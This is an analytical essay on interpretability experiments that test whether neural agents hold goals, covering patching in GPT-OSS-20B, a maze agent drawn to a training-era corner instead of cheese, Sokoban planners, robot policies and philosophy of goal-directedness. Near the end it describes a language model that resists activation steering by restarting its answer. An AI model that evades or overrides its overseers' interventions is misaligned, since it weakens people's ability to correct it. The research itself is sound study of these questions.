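Arghal and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning language model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave it a text picture of a grid, with one token per square. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a square marked G in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time and wrote out some reasoning before each.

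They first trained probes to read the contents of the grid from the residual stream, at a few fixed formatting tokens just before and after the reasoning. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe marked the true goal square as the goal 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, though it often marked neighbouring squares too. Its best single guess was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. The goal's approximate location can therefore be read from a single layer.

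For the patching experiment they used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in where either the agent or the goal stood. They kept only pairs in which no move was optimal in both grids and the model chose an optimal move in each before any patching. They then copied activations from one run into the other, in both directions, at four sites:

- all the tokens of the grid
- only the tokens of the squares that differed
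- the formatting tokens just before the reasoning
- the formatting tokens just after the reasoning

Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone changed the model's move in none of 456 runs. Patching every layer at once always changed the move, although according to the main text this worked only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the action. In a control, patching between runs where the best move should stay the same left the model's move unchanged in all 144 runs.

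Arghal and colleagues conclude that no single layer they tested holds the information that supports the choice of move. They interpret this to mean that the information is spread across layers, so an experimenter has to edit it in many places even though a probe can read it in one. They call the experiments preliminary and leave finding the smallest sufficient set of changes to future work.

They do not conclude that the model lacks a goal, and it would be a mistake to do so. They selected grids on which the move changed whenever the prompt changed, so information about where the agent and the goal stood must have reached the decision by some route that the patches did not capture. Some of the pairs moved the agent and not the goal, so if 0 out of 456 were evidence that the model has no target, it would be equally good evidence that the model doesn't register its own position.

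### What can patching every layer show?

The success with all layers is weaker evidence for a distributed variable than it seems, because replacing the activations at every layer is in effect the same as swapping the prompt. The two prompts differ only in the grid, and information about the grid can reach later tokens only through the activations of the grid's own tokens. If all of those activations, at every layer, come from the other run, then everything after them proceeds as it would have in that run.

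Patching the token immediately before the action gives an equally predictable result. The model computes its next-token scores from the final residual stream at that token, so copying the stream copies the other run's choice. Both patches would also succeed in a model that had merely memorised a move for every grid. They confirm that the patching procedure works, but they don't show what carries the target. Patching only the squares that differ is a slightly better test, because the grid tokens after those squares still contain any information they had already taken from the original squares.

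The control has a similar limit. A move that stays the same in 144 runs shows that patching didn't damage the model, but the move would also stay the same if the edit had no effect.

The failures at single layers are more informative, but editing one layer is not quite like editing one of five separate copies, because the residual stream carries its contents forward. Replacing the whole grid at layer 7 also gives the new grid to most of the layers above, so later tokens have read the old grid only in their first few layers. The distributed interpretation is right only if what those tokens picked up early outweighs everything they could read afterwards. That is possible, and later layers can also rebuild information from an intact part of the prompt, but the experiment doesn't show that either happened.

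Some of the runs probably had no chance of succeeding. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, and programmers usually count layers from 0, which would make layer 23 the last. If the patch replaced that layer's output at the grid tokens, no later layer could carry the new values to other tokens. The 456 runs may also cover only 19 pairs of grids, since four sites, three layers and two directions make 24 combinations, and every pair may have gone through all of them.

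Some evidence also suggests that the probes were reading a copy of the map that the model doesn't rely on. If the model chose its moves from the map decoded just before its reasoning, that map should predict the moves better than the true grid does, especially where the two disagree. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid would have been optimal on the decoded map, which they take as a sign that many mistakes come from a faulty picture of the grid. But of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size, and overall the true grid usually predicted the moves better. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one location each for the agent and the goal. Another possible explanation is that the model used the grid itself while reasoning and made little use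 of the summary at the formatting tokens.

### Could the written reasoning carry the decision?

The model's own text may also contain the choice of move. If GPT-OSS-20B has already written "I should move right", a patch at the grid tokens doesn't change those words, and the model can choose its move just by copying "right".

Arghal and colleagues observe that the model has usually settled on a move by the time it finishes reasoning, after which the probability of that move is close to 1. Their probe results fit this observation. Accuracy at decoding the grid fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while accuracy at decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Patching the tokens after the reasoning at one layer should therefore bring in much information about the other run's move, but it changed nothing, perhaps because the layers above could recover the original move from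 the text.

How far this explains the 456 failures depends on whether the model generated new reasoning after each patch, which Arghal and colleagues do not say. If they kept the old text, the patches to the grid came after the decision, so their failure is little evidence of how the model made that decision. If the model reasoned again, the failures are more impressive, because the patched grid could have influenced every step of the reasoning but never changed the outcome.

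The results give evidence both ways on whether the model wrote new reasoning after each patch. Patching the grid at every layer succeeded in all 456 runs. That would be surprising if the old text were still in place, since the model would have to go against its own written conclusion, but we should expect it with new text. On the other hand, the model's moves on 7-by-7 grids were optimal 97.3% of the time in the behavioural tests, where it sampled its words with some randomness. If it had sampled new reasoning after each patch, a few of the 456 runs should have ended in a different move by chance. That variation would disappear if it always took the most probable word. The written reasoning could therefore still explain the success, and that explanation doesn't depend on how many layers carry the target.

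### The location of a goal and the wish to reach it

Even a fully successful patch would have shown only that the model keeps track of where G is. Both prompts contain the same instruction, to reach G in as few steps as possible, and no patch altered it. When G moves, a model that follows the instruction goes to the new location for the same reason it went to the old one, so in that sense the location of G is a fact about the task, like the location of a wall.

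People who worry about the goals of AI systems usually mean a motive that the system carries from one task to another. Patching the location of G can't show whether GPT-OSS-20B has such a motive. Another experiment by Arghal and colleagues comes closer to testing for one. They put a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

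A tendency to collect keys is hardly a motive in any rich sense, but it persists when the instructions give it no purpose. The parts of the network that produce it, if any, need not be near the activations that record where G is. An experimenter could change the recorded location of G without affecting the tendency, or remove the tendency without affecting the model's ability to navigate.

### Is a variable still a cause if it is this hard to set?

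A sceptic can accept all of these criticisms and draw a different conclusion. We call something a cause because we can change it, leave other things alone, and see the effect change. If the only way to change the "target" of GPT-OSS-20B is to replace its activations at every layer, then the intervention leaves nothing else unchanged. Saying that the "target" determines the move would add nothing to the undisputed claim that the whole internal state determines it.

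A theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, strengthens this objection. If we may translate between a network and an algorithm in any way we like, however complicated, then any network that performs a task and meets some mild conditions on its size and layers implements every algorithm for that task. For an agent that reaches the marked square, we could find one translation on which it represents a target and another on which it follows a list of rules that don't involve one. So the existence of some complicated intervention that would "set the target" is no evidence that the agent has a target.

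Those who defend distributed variables reply that a value can have many realisers and still matter as a whole. Temperature causes ice to melt, for example, even though warming a room means speeding up an enormous number of air molecules. Geiger and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the crimson made it peck, because it would have pecked at scarlet too, so the cause that fits the effect is the redness.

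The same reasoning applies to the five copies. The agent turns right, and it would still have done so if the third layer's copy had encoded "left", so that copy is too specific to be the cause we want. But the agent would have turned left if its target had been on the left. On this view, we should expect a single edit to fail when the variable that matters is at a higher level.

This reply is sound but doesn't fully answer the theorem, because a contrived translation can also spread a variable over the whole network. We still need a way to tell a target with many realisers from one that exists only in the translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a very permissive standard for saying that a system implements an algorithm, but they ask more of an explanation. A good one should predict what the system will do in cases that nobody used to find the translation. They cite Huang and colleagues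 (2025), who located variables in language models by linear methods and could then predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. The translations that Sutter and colleagues' theorem guarantees are so intricate that the researchers struggled to learn them even knowing that they existed, and there is little reason to expect such translations to carry over to new cases.

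Geiger, Harding and Icard also require a form of modularity, meaning that setting the target and then the walls should give the same result as setting them in the opposite order. Temperature meets this standard, since we can warm a room without moving the furniture. The five copies might meet it too, since one simple rule reads every layer and changing three copies redirects the agent without affecting how it gets around obstacles.

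The number of components an experimenter has to change is therefore a poor test of whether a variable is real, and the sceptic is wrong to rely on it. But the defender can't add more components to the patch after every failure, or no experiment could count against the claim that the system has a goal. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching every layer copied the complete state from a run that already had the new target. This didn't give the experimenters a rule for setting a target they hadn't already put in a prompt, or show that they could set the target separately from the rest of the state. The model clearly uses the location of the goal, but these patches give no reason to think that it does so through a single variable, whether in one layer or across all of them.

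## What does it show when an agent is only partly redirected?

Editing one layer of GPT-OSS-20B never changed its move, and editing every layer always did. In most attempts to redirect an agent by editing its internals, the agent heads for the new target in some cases and carries on as before in others. A success rate of 60% doesn't mean that the experimenter has found 60% of a goal. In the other 40% of cases, an unedited part of the realiser may still have controlled the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have had a second goal that took precedence. Checking where the agent goes when the edit fails helps to distinguish these explanations.

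### Cheese and the corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied. It learned by trial and error in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent finds it in some mazes, but in others it passes the turn toward the cheese and heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

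Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The last of these still helped predict the choice after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, so cheese seems to attract this agent more when it is close by in the picture. If the agent only wanted to reach the cheese as soon as possible, the number of steps would matter and the straight-line distance would not, since it can't walk through walls.

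The researchers picked out the eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye and tested them by resampling, which meant overwriting those channels, with the agent at the fork, with their values from another maze. The agent's most likely action changed in 40% of cases across 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

The 40% is less of a shortfall than it looks, because the new location may lie in the same direction from the fork as the old one, and an agent already heading for the corner may have no reason to turn. The most we should expect from the intervention is therefore the rate at which the action changes when someone moves the cheese itself, which is certainly below 100%. The 11% shows that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location.

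A control experiment on eleven other, randomly chosen channels supports the link to cheese but makes the effect look small. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Resampling the cheese-tracking channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location varied and 0.88% when it stayed the same. Resampling the random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively, so only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the location varied. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only cheese. Averaging probably hides some of the difference, because most squares in a maze are corridors, where the sensible action is often the same wherever the cheese is.

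### Moving the target with one number

In channel 55, one of the eleven, Mini and colleagues set a single number to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a square they had chosen, and the agent often walked to that part of the maze. To measure how well this works across a maze, they used the normalised path probability. There is only one direct path between any two squares in these mazes, so for a path of *t* steps they multiplied the probabilities that the agent gives to the right action at each step and took the *t*-th root:

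path probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*).

Taking the root stops long paths from scoring badly just because they are long. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 whether the target is three steps away or thirty.

In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 across all the squares an agent could be sent to. Setting a number in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. The score is a root of the probability that the agent walks straight to the target, which compresses differences. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the agent does so 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), and a score of 0.695 means 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square did better than either edit.

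The measure doesn't distinguish refusal at one step from mild hesitation at every step. Suppose an agent follows the edit at nine of ten steps, taking each with probability 0.95, but takes the correct turn only 1% of the time at the one junction where the edit matters. It scores 0.60, the same as an agent that takes every step with probability 0.60.

The agent is much harder to send to squares far from the path between the start, at the bottom left, and the top right corner. Suppose it takes each step along that path with probability 0.95 and each step away from it with probability 0.5. A target ten steps along the path then scores 0.95, while a target five steps along it and five steps off it scores √(0.95 × 0.5) = 0.69. The measured scores fell with distance from the path, both with and without an edit. Editing raised them at every distance, so it still affected the far squares, but their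 scores started lower.

### Vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also made two steering vectors from whole sets of activations at the same layer. The cheese vector is the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely, across 100 mazes, to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The corner vector is the activations for a maze altered so that its open squares reach further into the top right, minus those for the original maze. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

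That last intervention failed, although the tendency it targeted is easy to see in the agent's behaviour. An experimenter who had only subtracted the corner vector might have concluded that the agent does not seek the corner.

The arithmetic suggests why each vector works one way only. At the start of a run, subtracting the cheese vector leaves

with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese,

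which is exactly the state that an empty maze produces. Adding the vector gives twice the first state minus the second, which probably corresponds to no maze at all. In the same way, adding the corner vector reproduces the state for the altered maze. Subtracting it takes away the effect of an opening that the original maze never had, and there is no reason why that should remove the agent's ordinary attraction to the corner.

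### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board.

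Linear probes could read two kinds of plan from that memory: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either can also be "never". All three layers carry both plans, and the probes did about equally well on each.

Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's plan by adding the probe's direction for the desired value to the memory of the relevant squares. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step of the game, they added the direction for "never" on the short route. On the first square of the long route, they added the direction for the move that leads along it, and stopped once the agent or the box had set off that way. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated everything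 with random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random baseline | Box's path | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the baseline tests, edits using random directions sent the agent the long way round in about 30% of levels. Results varied so widely across the five sets of random directions that some must have worked in most levels and others in hardly any. Disturbing the memory along the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it, regardless of what the disturbance represents. At layer 1, the box edits beat the random ones by only 25 percentage points, although the agent's path responds almost perfectly to edits at the same layer.

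These edits also changed only the agent's route, not what it was trying to achieve, because an edit counted as successful only if the agent still got every box onto a marked square. When such an edit fails and the agent takes the short route, it may be reaching the same end by better means.

### Channels that matter only some of the time

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed another network of the same design and found that single channels hold the plan, so they didn't need probes. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 20 mark where the agent will push boxes and in which direction, 10 mark where it will walk, and 29 combine several directions. Other channels extract the next action from these plans.

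To test the labels, the researchers edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take, on 10,000 moves from ordinary games. Editing the channels that pass on the next action worked 99.7% of the time. This is unsurprising, because those channels sit just before the output, so changing them is close to choosing the action for the agent. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent-movement channels only 53.2%.

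Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score to which moves were tested. The agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was. If the agent were pushing a box in half the moves, an edit that always worked in the other half would still score only 50%. This explanation is plausible but unchecked, because they did not score the two kinds of move separately.

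This can't explain the other low score reported by Taufeeque and colleagues, whose probe directions for the agent's movement worked only 20.7% of the time on the same test. They think the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan as well as to those that carry it. Such a probe predicts movement well, but an edit made with it is spread over channels that don't affect movement.

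Probe directions worked in 90% to 99% of levels for Bush and colleagues, who used a different network and a different test. They chose levels in which the agent had to walk to the boxes by one of two sensible routes, so its walking plan was in use and both routes led to a solution. They also repeated the edit to sustain its effect. Taufeeque and colleagues tested moves without selecting for such situations, and tried to make the agent take any other action, sensible or not. The success rate therefore depends on the situations in the test as much as on the part of the network being edited.

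### A robot that reaches for the red block

In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated pair of arms. One of them, Motus, predicts a short video of the near future together with its next 16 commands to the arms. They ran Motus with an instruction to pick up the red block, and replaced part of its internal representation of the predicted future with the corresponding part from a run that asked for the blue one. They also did the reverse. The camera images, arm positions and random noise stayed the same. They made 80 such swaps, from 20 starting arrangements of the blocks.

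The swap changed the commands to the arms' joints by 0.030 radians, or 1.7 degrees. The content of the swapped representation seems to matter, because a scrambled replacement of the same size changed the commands by only 0.003 radians. To test whether the new commands favoured the other block, the researchers calculated where they would take the grippers. For example, if the nearest gripper would end up 0.3 mm farther from the red block and 0.3 mm closer to the blue one, the preference has shifted 0.6 mm towards blue. The average shift was 0.560 mm, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 1.299 mm, so there may well be no real shift. Changing the whole instruction changed the commands by 0.096 radians and shifted the preference by 2.529 mm.

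Li and colleagues conclude that the actions respond to the swap, but they do not establish that the goal transfers. They add that the predicted future might still influence the goal. They never let the robot carry out the altered commands, and they describe the analysis as exploratory, partly because they added the cases with exchanged blocks after a first look at the results.

Their caution is right. The test swapped a trace of the instruction between runs, and it had very little chance of finding a transfer because the instruction itself rarely changed the robot's target. In ordinary runs on the same scene, Motus picked the requested block under both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs, and in 38 of 40 it touched a block of the same colour under both. The two runs in a swap therefore nearly always shared a target. Only two swaps, both from one starting arrangement, joined runs whose predicted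 videos showed different targets, and in those the preference shifted by 4.4 mm towards the old target instead of the new one. Even changing the whole instruction altered the first commands by less than the 0.220 radians produced by changing the random noise.

### Five explanations of partial success

When an agent is only partly redirected, unedited parts of the network may also implement its goal. The agent may have a competing goal, or use the edited variable only in some situations. The edit may have pushed the network outside its normal range. Or the agent may have no single goal to redirect, only a set of separate habits. Each explanation predicts something different about the failures.

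| Explanation | What the agent does when the edit fails | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Realisers left unedited | Goes on pursuing the old target | Editing more of the network |
| Competing goal | Pursues one particular alternative, even if the real target moves | Weakening the alternative |
| Variable used only in some situations | Ignores the edit in those situations, however strong it is | Testing where the variable is in use |
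| Edit outside the normal range | Behaves erratically, or shows no consistent response | A gentler edit, or values copied from a real run |
| Separate habits | Does what it usually does in that kind of scene, even if the real target changes | A separate edit for each habit |

A partly redirected agent should be judged against how often the unedited agent reaches its goals. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots receive the direction to the goal as an explicit input, through one known channel. In a U-shaped maze, they reached the goal 45.8% of the time with the correct direction and 0.2% of the time with the direction reversed. One edit was enough to destroy the behaviour because there was little room for other parts of the network to carry the goal. But an edit that sends these robots somewhere new could be expected to succeed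 at most 45.8% of the time, since they reach the goals they are properly given no more often than that.

#### The maze agent

Here the data favour two explanations together. The agent has a competing goal, and the edit missed some of the components that represent the cheese. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top right. This supports a competing goal, because the top right is a specific destination and is where the cheese had been in training. The agent also failed to reach real cheese in 28.6% of the runs with a fork, so even a complete edit of everything that represents the cheese would leave many failures.

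The pull of the corner doesn't explain why real cheese redirects the agent better than the edits do, since the corner is there in both cases. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also detect cheese. In support of this, editing more channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even when they made the single edit stronger. The edits may also work less well partly because they are crude. The game has 25 by 25 squares and the channel only 16 by 16 numbers, so one number can't mark a square exactly, and real cheese may raise several numbers at once. Copying all eleven channels from a maze with cheese at the target would remove this doubt. The resampling experiment copied them but recorded only a single decision, not a whole path.

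Redirecting the agent was also easier in the path experiments because the maze contained no cheese, so any unedited realisers were inactive. If the cheese had still been there, they would have kept marking its old location.

The data rule out the agent having only one goal. Its pursuit of cheese and its pursuit of edited locations each meet most of the criteria we would set for a goal, because the agent reaches both through mazes it has never seen, by whatever corridors lead there. Someone could object that these are two habits and not two goals, especially as nearness in the picture seems to trigger the agent's interest in cheese, but each habit would have to produce a different sequence of turns in each maze and still end at the same kind of place.

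#### The Sokoban planners

The best explanation for the partial effect of editing the agent-movement channels is that the network uses them only in some situations. The high success rates in the levels that Bush and colleagues built support this. The box edits seem more likely to have failed because other layers held copies of the plan that weren't edited. Success rose from 56% at layer 1 to 81% at layer 3, as we would expect if those copies could override an edit made further from the output. But edits to the agent's path show no such trend.

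The network can also undo a partial edit. Taufeeque and colleagues found that rival paths for the same box suppress one another, so the slightly stronger one soon eliminates the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both paths stayed active. An edit slightly weaker than the existing plan would therefore not change the agent's behaviour, while one slightly stronger would replace the plan completely. The network also keeps separate channels for the next ten or so moves and for later moves. The later-move channels can refill the near-term ones, so an edit to the near-term plan alone may not last.

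Some edits fail because they push the network's memory outside its normal range. Bush and colleagues found that edits succeeded less often when they were too strong, as well as when they were too weak. Writing directions onto more squares of the long route helped weak edits and harmed strong ones, which fits the idea that each added direction pushes the memory further from its normal range.

The mechanisms for the two kinds of path may also differ. When Bush and colleagues stopped writing "never" on the short route, the agent's path became much harder to change, while the box's path was less affected. They suggest that the agent plans its own walk largely by avoiding squares, and plans its pushes more by extending them in a direction. In another set of levels, where the agent always fails because its first push blocks a corridor, the right edits let it succeed. At layer 2, editing the agent's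 walking plan worked well, while editing the box's plan did no better than a random edit. At layer 3, editing the box's plan worked much better than editing the walking plan. An experimenter who tried only one edit at one layer could have concluded that the agent can be redirected or that it can't, depending on which edit and layer they chose.

Separate habits don't explain the agent's planning well as a whole. The network revised its plan when the researchers put a wall across its route during a game, and it planned routes for levels with five or six boxes although it had trained on four. The agent also usually takes the shorter path, and training penalized every step, but no channel seems to store path length. Instead, plans grow from both ends a square at a time, and the agent tends to take whichever path connects first. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with a 13-step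 path and a 7-step path that each lacked two squares, it chose the longer one. A search for a "prefer short paths" variable to edit would therefore have failed, even though the agent reliably behaves as if it had one.

Neither study tried to change where the agent thinks the boxes should go. Of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled, eight mostly mark the target squares, but the researchers scored only the channels for movement and for the next action. The partial successes in Sokoban are evidence about how the agent represents its plans, but they provide little evidence about whether it could be given a new goal.

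#### The robot policies

The ManipScope data favour separate habits, and this time the evidence comes from changing the real instruction. Li and colleagues replayed the same starting positions with instructions that named each candidate object in turn. Ten policies followed every instruction in only 39 of 1,000 starting positions (3.9%), compared with the 16% expected from choosing at random. In 68% of the positions, they moved the same object first whatever the instruction. An agent built on the language model GPT-6 followed every instruction in 44 of 50 positions, so the instructions were clear enough.

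The policies could handle the objects, and nine of the ten completed most of the training tasks from which the scenes derive. But they did not use the instruction to choose the object, and their training never required it, because each of those block tasks had only one fixed goal. In a task that involves ranking blocks by size, they moved the smallest block first in 193 of 200 runs with the usual instructions and in 182 of 200 when told to pick up the largest. The demonstrations they had learned from also began with the smallest. The policies completed this task in 161 of 200 runs with the usual instructions and in 71 of 200 with none, so the words still had some effect. When another AI system chose the target for one policy and left it to do the moving, the number of positions in which the policy followed every instruction rose from 0 out of 10 to 7, 6 and 3 out of 10 in three different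 scenes.

A variable used only in some situations better explains the results for two policies. LingBot-VA followed every instruction in all 10 positions of a scene with blocks of three colours, but did so in only 7 of the other 90 positions, where the instructions mostly described size or location. The policy π0.5 did so in 6 of the 10 colour positions and 2 of the other 90. Swapping these policies' representations of the instruction might redirect them between "red" and "blue" but not between "largest" and "smallest", and both results would be correct.

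Motus is harder to classify, because its habit is not just a fixed movement. It touched the red block first in 26 of 40 runs with the blocks in their original positions, and in 22 of 40 after the researchers exchanged the red and blue blocks, so its choice follows the block to some extent. Position also matters, since its choices of blue rose from 2 to 11 when the blue block was where the red one had been. A preference that follows an object to a new position has something in common with a goal. Swapping the two instructions could not have revealed this, because Motus has much the same preference under both.

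## Is recovery from an intervention itself a sign of a goal?

In the nineteenth century, some physiologists took a failed ablation as evidence of purpose. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. William James describes the argument that Eduard Pflüger and George Lewes built on such cases in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). On their argument, if the acid merely triggered a movement of the right leg, the stump would still move after the amputation and the left leg would stay still. But if the right leg had moved in order to remove the acid, another leg should take over.

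An interpretability researcher could likewise argue that if an agent still reaches its usual destination after someone removes the component that seemed to carry a goal, it must have been trying to get there. Someone else could take the same result as evidence against a goal.

But the frog's recovery may not be a sign of a goal. James mentions that the stump sometimes just moves through the air, and he declines to say whether Pflüger and Lewes represented the facts fairly. The spinal cord might contain a backup reflex that moves the left leg whenever the irritation lasts, and this reflex would need no more purpose than the first.

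Pflüger's experiments, which Klein (2016) dates to 1853, caused a dispute because many people regarded purposive behaviour as a sign of consciousness. But a goal need not involve consciousness. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which presents one philosophical theory, holds that a system can be goal-directed without intentionality, meaning without having thoughts about its goal.

### Persistence and plasticity

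The philosophers who made recovery a criterion wanted one that would fit people, simple organisms and machines alike. In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff proposed that a goal-directed system changes its behaviour as needed to attain its goal. Ernest Nagel later gave two signs of such a system, which Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, states as follows:

- Behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions.
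- Behaviour is persistent with respect to a state if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external changes that threaten to prevent that state.

The usual example of persistence is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. An ablation is an internal change that threatens an outcome, so a network that adjusts and still produces the outcome is persistent by definition.

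Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn the two signs into measurements and try them out on bacteria swimming towards food and a person following heat. Persistence is how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Suppose we move the grid agent from its route to a random square. If 90% of its next steps lead towards the marked square, compared with 50% for an agent that moves at random, it is persistent. To measure plasticity, we compare the agent's paths with the shortest ones. An agent that takes 12 steps from 10 squares away and 24 steps from 20 squares away takes 1.2 extra steps for each extra square of distance, while a perfect agent would take 1.

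Both properties come in degrees, and Lee and McShea find them partly independent. They set no cut-off above which a thing has a goal, and they say that we can't decide whether to call a system goal-directed from the numbers alone. They designed the measures for things that people already agree have goals, and there is no such agreement about neural networks.

### The marble in the bowl

Measuring persistence and plasticity isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. A marble in a bowl is persistent, because it rolls back to the bottom however often we push it away, and plastic, because it does so from any side. A pendulum returning to rest has both properties too, but hardly anyone thinks that either object has a goal. Nagel replied that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, so that the value of one doesn't fix the value of another. The marble doesn't meet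 this condition, because how far we push it determines the force that pulls it back.

Bedau tries six versions of this reply and rejects them all. Requiring two independent variables lets in a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces lets in a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel's later version requires the system's own structure to bring about the balance between disturbing and restoring forces. This lets in the marble in a bowl, which stops returning if the bowl is smashed, just as a steam engine stops holding its speed if its governor is removed. Requiring complexity doesn't help either, because Bedau can describe a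 pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal.

Bedau argues that behaviour must be of value to something to count as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl becomes part of a goal-directed system if it serves as some creature's organ of balance, even though it rolls exactly as before. If this is right, experiments on a network's internal causes could not by themselves settle whether the network has a goal.

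Other philosophers are less worried about separating goal-directed systems from the rest. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, finds that food-seeking animals, thermostats, torpedoes and evolution all involve a thing that moves within a larger structure. A marble in a bowl also fits that description fairly well. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, questions the assumption, shared by Nagel and his rivals, that goal-directedness is an objective property and not something people project onto nature.

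An older test from William James works well enough in practice to distinguish pursuing a goal from a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever and never go around it. When a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo will take any path to a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and end up where they do by accident. If we glue a ridge across the bowl, the marble likewise comes to rest against the ridge. The test is imperfect, since enough shaking would get the marble over, but it checks whether a system will move away from its target in order to reach it, which a simple return to equilibrium doesn't involve.

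### A language model that starts again

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report a recovery that looks more like Romeo's than the marble's. They asked five models 38 practical questions and steered the answers towards unrelated topics. Most of their steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They steered throughout each answer, adding the chosen direction at one layer for every token the model wrote.

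In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards the topic of human body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law in optics. Another language model graded the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in about half of these, or 3.8% of all trials, its last attempt scored higher than its first. The four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. Steering directions made from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on the autoencoder. The study can't show whether the large model differs from the others because of its size, its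 design or its training.

Lee and McShea's definition requires a comparison with chance. If a second attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution as the first, it would score higher up to half the time, and more often if restarts tend to follow bad first attempts. An improvement rate of about half is therefore weak evidence that the model corrects itself.

The 3.8% also depends on how the researchers set up the test. They tuned the strength of each steering intervention so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100, because weaker steering changed little and stronger steering produced gibberish. They also left out abstract features, because models have trouble recognising that kind of steering as abnormal. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the figure leaves out answers that drifted back to the question without comment. A second judge, meant to catch these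 silent recoveries, often flagged recoveries that hadn't happened. A human gave an average of 3.3 to answers that this judge had rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery, partly because the judge had counted some that never went off topic.

### Detecting the error and staying on topic

A restart might mean that something inside the model detected the interference. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had the same model continue them as its own answers, without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of trials, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When they steered the model throughout its answers to the same questions, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of trials, and about half of those restarts helped.

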